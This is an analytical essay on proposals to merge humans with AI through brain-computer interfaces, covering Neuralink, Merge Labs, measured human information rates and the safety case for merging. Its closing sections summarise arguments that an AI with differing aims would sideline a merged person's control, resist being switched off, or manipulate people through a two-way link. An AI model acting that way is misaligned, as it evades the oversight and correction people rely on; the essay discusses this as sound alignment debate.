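Musk often speaks as if survival were at stake. In an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed the rest into small habitats and zoos. Gorillas lost their forests because people wanted the land and cared too little about gorillas, and slightly cleverer gorillas would probably have lost them too. Likewise, being a bit faster would protect people from a hostile superintelligence only if it brought them near its level. Urban raised this difficulty with Musk, saying that even with an interface to the whole brain, a person would think far more slowly than a computer. Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but called it "directionally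 correct", and asked why anyone would go in a different direction. Two other directions would be working on the aims of AI and slowing its development.

The evidence on income in 2026 is mixed. Small's *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) reports that Altman said in May he had expected far more white-collar jobs to have gone by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) notes that openings for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen by over 18 per cent in a year, while all openings fell by 4.3 per cent. Some employers have replaced workers with AI, though. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* mentions the games company King, which laid off developers who had just built AI tools to do their work.

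These cases involve AI that is well short of superintelligence, so they can't show what would happen to wages later. But even in the worst case, merging looks like poor protection, because an employer has no reason to pay extra for a person attached to an AI that can do the job by itself. People without jobs could live on investments, much as Hanson's retired humans do, or on public payments funded by taxes on AI, as long as the law continued to protect them.

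The premise is most convincing when applied to influence. People could be safe and rich in a world run by machines and still have no effective say in it, because they could not follow the decisions well enough to object. "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," Musk said at a Neuralink presentation quoted by Verdict. He said a high-bandwidth link would let people "go along for the ride", though that phrase does not imply they would have any control.

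### Ball's case for fusion

Ball develops this worry without assuming a hostile AI. He begins with writing, which he calls a thought technology. He argues that people could make only the simplest deductions before they could see their thoughts on a page, so writing changed how they thought as well as recording their thoughts. He expects AI to have a similar effect. He predicts that everyone will soon have an expert assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a thousand-person one, and that these systems will also deal with one another in ways that people may not understand in detail. Ball concludes that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way" for people to keep up with the resulting flood of information, invention and complexity, and that humans may lose their primacy if they don't try.

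He mostly has non-invasive devices in mind. Some of Apple's earphones already adjust what the wearer hears, and he imagines a future pair that could also read the brain's electrical activity from outside the skull. An AI with enough access to these signals might detect connections between ideas that a person had only half noticed, turn them into instructions and have another model write the essay the person intended. The AI would benefit too, because it could draw on tacit knowledge, which people use but can't write down.

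Ball is less sure of his conclusion than Musk is. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this technology would let people keep pace, and suggests that a breakthrough in user interface design might be enough. His prediction that each person will be like the chief executive of a vast organisation gives some support to this suggestion. Chief executives use summaries, audits and the power to dismiss people to manage thousands of employees who know more than they do, without any link to those employees' brains. Those methods might fail with a staff far more intelligent than the boss, but Ball would still need to show why a brain link would work better.

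He also says that people who merge are likely to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and doubts that markets alone would leave anyone free to refuse. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that many in Silicon Valley also expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

This kind of pressure could be real even if AI never threatened anyone. When one spectator in a stadium stands up to see better, everyone behind soon has to stand too. Similarly, each person has a reason to merge once others have, but this doesn't show that humanity is better off if everyone merges. The same pressure is at least as good an argument for agreeing on rules before anyone merges.

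### Merge Labs

Altman is trying to build the link himself through Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company that came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in early-stage (seed) funding. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced that OpenAI was taking part in the round and would work with the company on AI models for science. Altman co-founded Merge Labs "in a personal capacity" with the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig and the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman.

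Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that Merge Labs wants to avoid putting anything into brain tissue that could damage it, as electrodes can. Electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons near them. Ultrasound can travel many centimetres and, according to Norman, still pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across, which is larger than a typical neuron's cell body. To get a clearer signal, the company would introduce proteins that attach to neurons and make each cell's activity detectable by ultrasound. Ultrasound can also alter brain activity, so the same approach might eventually send information into the brain. The first device might rest on the membrane around the brain, and a later one might sit outside the head.

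Much of this does not exist yet. The company has not explained how the proteins would get into the brain. The likely method is gene therapy, which would give neurons the instructions to make them. But no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The founders plan to begin with patients and hope to reach the general public later.

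The company's stated mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", with no mention of rival species. Blania did start thinking about such a device because he expected very capable AI, possibly soon. He considers the device as important as that AI itself because he thinks it would make the technology meaningful to people and widen their experience. One can share that hope without believing that people must merge with AI to avoid losing to it.

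### Can people merge in time?

Musk chose implants over genetic enhancement because a child takes twenty years to grow up, and he told Urban that people don't have that long. The last premise therefore depends on how quickly brain-computer interfaces develop compared with AI.

Forecasts for AI differ partly because they refer to different things. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do the full range of human mental work. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and "full AGI" for one that can also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, as The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* explains. Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with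 that forecast, according to CNA.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more strictly. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave the same figure. The dates they gave assume that this happens.

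However, Neuralink's trials have so far recruited people with paralysis or severe speech loss. Musk forecast in July 2024 that a thousand patients would have implants by 2026, but Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports 21 trial participants in late January 2026. No regulator had approved a Neuralink device by the end of October, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). The company still plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Merge Labs expects to need longer, according to its launch statement, quoted in Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026).

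| Who made the forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, in CNA, September 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50 per cent likely by 2028 |
| Legg, in The Decoder | Full AGI | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition | Median 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2047 |
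| Musk, in Wait But Why, 2017 | An interface usable by people with no disability | 2025 to 2027 |
| The technology writer Ramez Naam, in Wait But Why, 2017 | People starting to get interfaces for non-medical reasons | Possibly not until about 2067 |
| Neuralink, in UNIAN | First implants in healthy people | By 2030 |
| Merge Labs, in Observer, 2026 | Its interface combined with advanced AI | "In decades rather than years" |

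If Legg is right, full AGI could arrive in the early 2030s, when at best a few healthy people might be trying out their first implants. Merge Labs might have the decades it needs if the institute's panel is right, though on Naam's estimate even 2050 would be too early. The panel may be too cautious. Its groups gave median forecasts of between three and four hours for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. One early result on software doesn't show when AI will master every profession, but it is a reason to give Legg's dates more weight than the panel's medians alone would suggest.

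The first implants for healthy people would also be a long way from a merger. In November 2026 Neuralink showed a trial participant using an implant to give orders to the AI agent Grok, which can carry out tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) says this was a prototype tested with one person and that the company had released no detailed figures on speed or accuracy. The implant is a valuable tool for someone who can't move or speak, but the person still decides and the agent carries out the order as it would a typed one.

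An earlier arrival of superhuman AI would therefore make merging more urgent but less likely to be ready in time. Advocates can reply that AI will speed up the work. OpenAI expects it to accelerate bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering at Merge Labs, and it may well do so. But if designing the link takes a very advanced AI, people face the same gap as on Kurzweil's timetable. They would have to live safely alongside that AI while surgeons test implants and patients learn to use them, so the merger would come too late to protect them during that period.

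Altman avoids the problem in his essay only by using "merge" in the loose sense, in which the merge began with phones and social media. But he himself complains that these technologies control their users.

### Tools or a rival species

In May 2026 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them", as quoted in Quotewise's *we want to build tools to augment and elevate people*. He was responding to fears about jobs and added that people who didn't want to work hard would not have to.

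The 2026 statement fits Altman's hopes in the 2017 essay but not his argument there. In both, he rejects a future in which machines replace people, and a brain interface could be one of the tools he has in mind. But in 2017 he treated AI as a second species that would compete with humans for dominance and that nobody could prevent. In 2026 he writes as if a company can choose to make tools instead. If it can, and its competitors do the same, there is no rival species and people don't have to merge to avoid a conflict with it. If other companies will build the entities anyway, the 2017 argument still holds, but OpenAI's good intentions offer little protection.

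OpenAI's own goals also make it hard to maintain the distinction between AI as a tool and AI as an entity. Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* notes that the company's mission statement still defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system sounds more like an entity than a tool, whatever its makers intend.

In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that a key long-term role for people will be to decide what is worth doing. People could keep that role without an implant if AI systems remained under human control. In 2017 Altman wanted a merger because he doubted that they would.

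## How much information a person can exchange with a machine

Musk founded Neuralink because he believed people are too slow at getting their thoughts into machines. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes him: "we have a bandwidth problem. You just can't communicate through your fingers." On this view, the brain thinks faster than the hands and mouth can communicate, and an implant that bypassed them would let much more of a person's thought reach an AI.

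Musk has also made forecasts in bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (2024), he expected Neuralink to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) within five years. On 30 October 2026 he wrote on X that the output of Neuralink's first product, Telepathy, would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years", as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports. For that to happen, an implant must carry more information per second than hands and speech do, and people must have more to send.

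### Three meanings of bandwidth

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes three quantities that enthusiasts often confuse. Interface capacity is how many neural signals a brain-computer interface can record or stimulate per second, and it grows with the number and quality of the electrodes. Decodable neural information is what software can reliably distinguish in those signals, such as whether someone is trying to move a hand left or right. Behavioural throughput is the rate, in bits per second, at which a person's choices determine what happens in a task.

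These quantities can differ greatly for the same device. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Zheng and Meister estimate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second. If every electrode picked up one such neuron, and no two neurons carried the same information, the implant would receive about 10,000 bits per second. The best Neuralink user so far has controlled a cursor at about 11 bits per second. Most of the information the neurons carry is unrelated to where the user wants to move the cursor, and the software misreads some of the rest.

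### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, reviewed measurements of behavioural throughput from the better part of a century. Their main example is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The last factor is small because English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per character, whereas a letter picked at random from the alphabet would carry 4.7 bits. Typists depend on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they copy random letters.

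The general formula is I = H(A) − H(A|C). H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions, which measures how uncertain an observer is about what the person will do next. If the possible actions have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, H(A) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. It is zero for a typist who makes no mistakes, because the manuscript determines every keystroke. How hard the typist strikes a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

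A typist's fingers might be what limits their speed, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one of them takes 65 bits. One record holder inspected and memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second with little movement. The solver then spent a similar time turning the cube. If the hands were the main limit, the inspection should have been much quicker than the turning.

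| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | About 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the highest rank | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
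| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

The senses take in far more. One cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and the six million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 gigabits (1.6 billion bits) per second. Zheng and Meister round this to one gigabit per second and divide it by ten bits per second to get a ratio of 100 million, which they think may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. They attribute much of the gap to the senses processing many things in parallel while thought handles one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another.

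Zheng and Meister use the term "the Musk illusion" for Musk's belief that a wealth of thought is trapped inside him. At ten bits per second, a person could do any one of about 1,000 (2¹⁰) different things in the next second, and having that choice feels like being able to do them all at once. Zheng and Meister predict that a telephone would serve Musk as well as any implant, because his brain would still communicate with a computer at only about ten bits per second.

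### Is it a real limit?

The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough estimate. The results in the table differ by a factor of ten, partly because of the method. The estimate for speaking is three times the estimate for listening because it includes much of the redundancy that the typing calculation removes. This imprecision hardly matters when explaining a 100-million-fold gap, but it matters more to someone considering an implant, because going from 10 bits per second to 40 would be a large practical gain.

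The ratio of 100 million is also weak evidence about how much thought people have but can't communicate. It compares everything the eye could transmit with only the choices that affect a task. A security camera may send millions of bits per second to a guard who needs to know only whether someone is at the door, but that doesn't mean the guard has a bandwidth problem. The ratio shows how much information the brain discards, and most of that is no use to an AI partner either.

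Throughput is hard to define without a task that has a right answer, so the survey leaves out activities such as dancing and dreaming. Bits also don't measure how much a message achieves. A regular customer who asks for "the usual" conveys a complete order in two words because the barista already knows the rest. Likewise, an AI that knew its user well could act on very short messages. Knowledge adds up even at a slow rate, though to less than one might expect. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed ten bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than four gigabytes.

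The most serious objection is that people may have a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that no existing test can detect. Every result in the table depends on someone acting through a body or reporting afterwards what they took in. Jiang doubts that implants can speed up expression by orders of magnitude, but considers the size of any such stream an open empirical question. The cubing result counts against a very large stream, but solvers have to memorise the cube as well as see it, so memory may limit their speed. Zheng and Meister reply that card memorisers who must wait five minutes before recalling the pack take in information at a similar rate. The length of storage is therefore probably not the limit, though this doesn't show how fast someone could think if they had nothing to store.

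Zheng and Meister also consider whether the brain absorbs a great deal of information unconsciously. In one experiment, researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex changed to match. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180, so a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The calculation covers only one kind of unconscious learning, but anyone who believes the brain absorbs much more this way still has to say what that information is.

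Jiang adds an argument from evolution. Brain volume varies several thousandfold across mammals, yet brain rhythms have kept nearly the same frequencies. One proposed reason is that muscles work at a similar speed in all mammals, and the brain has to time its commands to the muscles it controls. If so, brains never needed to form intentions much faster than bodies could carry them out. This explanation is speculative, but it weakens the comparison with a computer, whose processor isn't designed to match the speed of output devices such as printers.

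### When a decoded signal becomes a message

Jiang pictures the three quantities as a funnel. The widest part is everything the electrodes can record. Software can interpret only part of that, and the person means to communicate only part of what the software interprets. People may think of a word and not use it, prepare a movement and cancel it, or feel an irritation they would never voice. More electrodes would pick up more of this unexpressed activity.

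In Jiang's account, a decoded state counts as someone's expression only once that person has selected, recognised and authorised it. This is partly because law and ordinary conversation hold people responsible for what they say, which makes sense only if they know what they have said and can stand by it. It is also partly because attention and working memory limit how quickly anyone can check decoded states. As recording improves, these states could accumulate faster than the person can review them.

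Users can confirm more than one word at a time, and Jiang accepts that software which predicts their words can bring real gains. Dean Ball has imagined earphones that would detect a half-formed idea and have an AI write the essay the wearer intended. At the reading speeds in the table, the wearer could check a 1,000-word essay in two to three minutes, while typing it at 120 words a minute would take more than eight. Checking would be perhaps three or four times as fast as typing, before any corrections. To go much faster, the wearer would have to approve text without reading it, and it would then be difficult to say in what sense the essay expressed their thoughts.

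Sending information into the brain is difficult for a different reason. Jiang uses the piano to explain why a skill could not be installed like a program, the way some enthusiasts hope. A pianist's skill depends on the strength and shape of the hands, the feel of the keys, the ability to predict a sound and the habit of correcting errors as they occur. Cortical activity copied from a pianist into another person would have to fit that person's muscles, senses and past practice. Stimulation might speed up learning by giving richer feedback, but the learner would still have to practise with their own body. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write facts or abstract ideas into a brain. This matters to the merger debate because few people want to join with an AI to gain physical skills.

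### What implants have achieved

According to The Debrief, Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, lost the use of his body below the shoulders in a diving accident. He received his implant in January 2024. Axios' *How Elon Musk's Neuralink brain chip got approval for a human trial* (2024) quotes Musk as saying that the goal was to let someone like Stephen Hawking communicate faster than a speed typist or an auctioneer. Arbaugh set a record for controlling a cursor with an implant, at 4.6 bits per second, and later reached 8.0, according to the VR & AR Wiki. He was trying to match a Neuralink engineer who had scored about 10 with an ordinary mouse. He did this even though some of the threads had pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery. Musk said on a podcast that only 10 to 15 per cent of Arbaugh's electrodes were working.

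Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that the record had reached 11.32 bits per second by October 2026, up from 10.39. Neuralink says this is faster than most able-bodied people. The company trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants. Some of them now spend about 10 minutes a week calibrating the device instead of 10 minutes a day, which may be more useful than the higher speed. Neuralink's newly approved pivotal trial, LINK, is for people with ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will test how well they can operate digital devices by thought and whether the implant stays safe and reliable.

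Speech implants decode the brain activity that occurs when someone tries to talk. The news report *«Телепатия»* (2026) says that one participant in VOICE, Neuralink's speech trial, reached 75 words a minute in the first week. The software chose from a vocabulary of 125,000 words and got 5.8 per cent of the words it produced wrong. Academic researchers have a longer record. UC Davis Health (2026) reports that Casey Harrell used a speech implant at home for two years, producing nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute. Harrell rated 92 per cent of the sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

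On 29 October 2026 Neuralink described a 72-hour session in which its engineers built new features at the home of a VOICE participant. One was the prototype that lets him give orders to Grok by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and then the task. Tesla Mag notes that the company presented this as an early illustration of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow. It illustrates at least as well that a slow link is enough to direct a powerful agent. By the typing formula, a ten-word instruction contains about 50 bits and takes eight seconds at 75 words a minute, after which the agent might work for an hour. Zheng and Meister make a similar point about robots that predict what their users want, with the example of a paralysed person who needs to say only "Siri: sip beer".

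Another prototype from the same session is relevant to Jiang's argument about confirmation. Participants used to press a button to start and stop speech decoding, but the new software infers from brain activity when the man is trying to talk. This makes conversation easier for someone who can't use his hands, but it also replaces his deliberate permission with a guess about his intentions. The quick ways to correct errors that the engineers tested therefore help keep the words his own.

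### Two hundred bits per second, in sheep

The highest transfer rate comes from Paradromics, which makes a rival implant called Connexus. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports over 200 bits per second, against about 10 for electrodes on the surface of the brain and about 1 for devices inside blood vessels. According to Paradromics' *Think Fast*, the researchers implanted the device in sheep's auditory cortex, which handles sound, and played controlled sequences of tones. Software then worked out from the recorded brain activity which tones the sheep had heard. The total delay was 56 milliseconds, and at a delay of 11 milliseconds the system still exceeded 100 bits per second.

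In one demonstration, sheep with brain implants heard a text written by people and encoded as tones, with a sequence of five for each letter. Software recovered the text from the implant signals at the pace of a skilled reader. In Jiang's terms, the experiment measured decodable neural information, not behavioural throughput. It is good evidence that an implant can carry more than the roughly 40 bits per second that Paradromics estimates speech requires. It does not show whether a person could produce 200 bits of deliberate choices per second, which nobody has come close to doing.

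### Comparing words with cursors

Zheng and Meister's typing formula allows different communication systems to be compared on one scale. At five characters a word and one bit a character, words per minute divided by 12 gives bits per second.

| System or activity | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant decoding attempted finger movements, Brown University | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 | 3.3 |
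| Speech implant at home, UC Davis Health | 56 | 4.7 |
| Neuralink's VOICE trial, one participant | 75 | 6.3 |
| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for VOICE | 140 | 11.7 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13.3 |

The lowest figure is the top speed in a study reported in Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Only 1.6 per cent of words in that study were wrong. The speed of 40 words a minute and the target of 140 come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The conversion ignores errors, so the true rates are slightly lower.

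The cursor record of 11.32 is not directly comparable with the figures in this table, so it does not show that the cursor beats the speech implant. In cursor tests, the user typically selects targets at random positions on a grid. Every target is equally likely, so each correct choice counts for roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of targets. English letters are partly predictable, so the formula counts each one for less than it would if all letters were equally likely.

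If the record holder used the cursor to type on a screen with 27 keys, for the letters and a space, each selection would count as log₂ 27, or 4.75 bits. A rate of 11.32 bits per second would then mean about 2.4 keys a second, or roughly 29 words a minute. The typing formula would score the same typing at 2.4 bits per second. The VOICE participant has a lower score than the record holder, at 6.3 bits per second, but would produce text more than twice as fast. Chip.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and ways of counting, so even two cursor scores may not be comparable.

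Neuralink's target for speech is about the rate at which people already type and talk. By the same arithmetic, the megabit per second that Musk forecasts would be over 80,000 times as fast, or 200,000 English words every second, the length of two or three novels. Human implant results so far are close to natural rates or below them, as Zheng and Meister would predict. But a young technology would probably pass through this range whether or not higher rates were possible, so the results don't yet rule out a faster inner stream. Better evidence for one would be a user who, with practice, produced text several times faster than people can speak and still recognised every sentence as what they meant to say.

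### What a faster link could change

People who can't move or speak have the most to gain. Even five bits per second can let them hold a conversation, and doubling that would let them keep up with other speakers. Higher interface capacity helps even though the final message is small, because the signal that carries it is faint and mixed with other brain activity. Jiang also expects finer control of artificial limbs, a sense of touch to guide them, and implants that detect an approaching seizure in time to prevent it.

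Someone who can already type or talk has less to gain from an implant. It could save effort, free the hands and perhaps make them a few times faster, but a person who can describe a task in one sentence doesn't need to send a megabit of data to assign it. Sending information from the machine to the person is harder. An AI can write much faster than anyone can read, and none of these trials tested a way to convey a written argument other than through the eyes and ears.

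Advocates of a deeper merger can reply that these limits concern a person talking to a machine, whereas they want the machine to become part of the person. The parts of a brain exchange information without the person approving it. The optic nerve, for example, can carry up to about 100 megabits per second. Kurzweil's artificial neocortex would need a connection of this kind, so the limit of ten bits per second would not apply to it. The reply is sound, but such an implant would have to read from and write to enormous numbers of neurons in the areas that do the thinking, while today's speech and cursor implants read from a small patch of the brain that controls movement.

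Even then, the person might still be able to think about only one thing at a time. Zheng and Meister point out that the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains, yet seems to manage only one task at a time. Since nobody knows what causes this limit, there is no particular reason to expect that more neocortex would remove it. An extension might improve each decision by supplying better memories or options, while the person still made decisions at about the same rate.

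## Whether merging would make a superintelligence safe

A slow link between a person and an AI would matter less if the two always had the same aims. Some advocates of merging believe a close enough link would guarantee this, because an AI that is part of a person would have no interests of its own. In 2016 Musk told an interviewer that a merger open to everyone would solve the control problem, the problem of how people can stay in charge of machines smarter than they are, because "we are the AI collectively". The philosopher Robert Long quotes the remark in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021).

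### The AI as a third layer of the mind

The best version of the claim is in Tim Urban's 2017 article for Wait But Why. Urban points out that the emotional and reasoning parts of the brain, the limbic system and the cortex, already feel like one person. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". Musk's digital layer would feel like part of that same person. Someone whose AI found an answer would feel that they had thought of it, and disagreeing with the AI would feel like being torn between working and putting work off. Musk thinks the speed of the link between brain and AI determines whether this happens. If people communicate too slowly, he says, the AI "is just going to go by itself".

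Urban admits that he struggled to keep the idea clear in his mind. It made sense to him one night while he was rereading Musk's words, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, both of them ended up confused. He kept going back to imagining the AI as an outside voice talking to him.

The most persuasive part of Musk's analogy is the idea that a more capable system can serve a simpler one. In *Human Civilization and AI* (2018), he said that most of the cortex's computing power goes into making the limbic system happy, even though people may believe their thinking part is in charge. If he is right, the cortex already serves a simpler system in every human brain, and a superintelligent layer might serve both the cortex and the limbic system.

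Feeling that something is part of oneself is a poor guide to whether it serves one's aims. A smoker's craving feels like the smoker's own, yet it can still defeat a sincere wish to quit. Something that is actually part of a person can also harm them, as cancer cells do even though they descend from the patient's own cells.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, replies that Musk's analogy fails because the limbic system is not a more intelligent planner than the cortex with different goals. That is true, but the analogy compares the AI to the cortex, which is the better planner of the two, so niplav also needs to explain why the cortex doesn't pursue aims of its own.

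Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* presents a possible explanation from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem can do little useful at birth. The steering subsystem, which evolution largely fixed in advance, sends it reward signals for things like food, warmth, play and company, and these signals shape what a person learns to want. Because the steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a reputation, Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict its reactions, which connects inborn feelings such as shame to ideas a person acquires later. Asterisk acknowledges that much of the theory still needs testing.

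If Byrnes is right, the cortex serves older parts of the brain because they have trained it since birth. An AI company trains its models on other signals, long before anyone could connect one to a brain, and a fast cable would not undo that training. *Alignment as Neural Integration* uses the picture of layers more carefully, to pose the problem of how a new cognitive layer could stay accountable to the emotions and motives of the people it serves.

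This objection might not apply to a prosthesis with the same basic architecture as the brain. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy suggest in a 2015 survey, quoted in the comments on niplav's article, that such a prosthesis could gradually integrate with the brain and leave a person's values roughly as they were. If it also learned from the person's own reward signals, merging would partly align it, but not fully. People already trigger their reward signals without getting what those signals evolved to promote, for example by taking opioids, and a much more capable learner would probably find many more ways to do so.

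### What each kind of proposal would have to achieve

Long divides the ways brain-computer interfaces might help with advanced AI into enhancement, merger and aid to alignment. He takes this distinction from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg.

Enhancement means making people more intelligent. niplav imagines users who hold about eleven items in mind instead of seven, or who send a colleague a complicated idea whole instead of explaining it. Enhancement would reduce the danger only if it helped people who make AI safe more than people who make it powerful. Both could use the same implants, so niplav expects no net benefit unless the devices increase wisdom as well as intelligence, or a company supplies them only to safety researchers. A more ambitious hope is to make some people so intelligent that nobody needs an artificial superintelligence, but power might corrupt those people.

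To be safe, a merged system would have to follow the person's wishes even when its AI part could score better on its own objective by ignoring them. Long says that it is unclear what merging would look like and that the strategy is quite unpopular among AI safety researchers.

Aid to alignment means using brain data to improve the methods developers use to give an AI good aims. It needs less advanced hardware than enhancement or merger, which require devices that both read from and write to the brain, and probably breakthroughs in implants. Long thinks aid to alignment might need only a reading device worn outside the skull. To be useful, the brain data would have to reveal something about people's aims that they could not convey more easily by talking, typing or making choices.

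### Is it more than a faster connection?

After looking for a clear public account of how merging with an AI would make it safe, niplav found none, and thought it worrying that an entire company rested on the idea. The article therefore sketches some possible designs. In one, the AI shows a person a set of outcomes, reads from the person's brain how desirable each one seems, and pursues the most desirable. In another, people replace the part of the AI that makes long-term plans, since that part may be the most likely to produce dangerous plans. In a third, the person can overrule any of the AI's decisions.

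These designs partly answer the objection that merger is underspecified, but the brain link adds little to them, because people can rate outcomes, write plans and press a stop button with their hands. niplav concludes that most merger proposals only speed up interaction between people and computers, which does little for safety unless some form of interaction already makes AI systems safe.

This is a strong objection to today's implants, which send commands that their users could have typed. It is weaker against an artificial neocortex like Kurzweil's, which would exchange signals that nobody could put into words. Its advocates would still have to show that this new kind of interaction is safer.

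Speed still has some value. An implant might let a supervisor check an AI's work twice as fast, but niplav points out that the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as fast or as intelligent. It may not disappear completely, because a supervisor who checks samples doesn't have to match the AI step for step, and even a temporary advantage could be valuable while developers are testing the first dangerous systems. But to keep the advantage, people would have to keep doubling their speed for as long as AI did, and measurements of human throughput give little reason to expect that. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about one and a half times as highly as before, but still thought other safety work more promising.

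### An AI with other aims

A person who can overrule an AI is an obstacle to it whenever their aims differ. niplav argues that an AI that tries to achieve its goals as fully as possible would therefore have a reason to remove the person's influence, and that merging doesn't change this. Bostrom's point that almost any AI would have reasons to avoid being switched off also applies to a merged AI. The AI could remove a merged person's influence without injuring anyone, by disregarding the signals from their brain or by offering them only choices that suited its own plans.

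*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) describes a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to make an AI uncertain about its true objectives. The AI could then treat a person's attempt to stop it as evidence that it had misunderstood what people want, which would give it a reason to comply. If engineers can build such an AI, it need not resist its human partner. But the same design would make an AI in a distant data centre accept an ordinary off switch. The safety would come from the AI's objectives, not from the merger, so niplav's objection still applies to merging with any AI that lacks such objectives.

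### What a two-way link exposes

A link that can write to the brain also gives an AI, or whoever controls it, a new way to influence the person. Humans have had to deal with lies and pressure from each other throughout their history, but niplav argues that the brain has no comparable defence against hostile interference with its own activity. Restricting a device to a few regions might not be enough, because the brain isn't made of neatly separate modules. Urban similarly worries that hackers could change people's opinions without their knowing.

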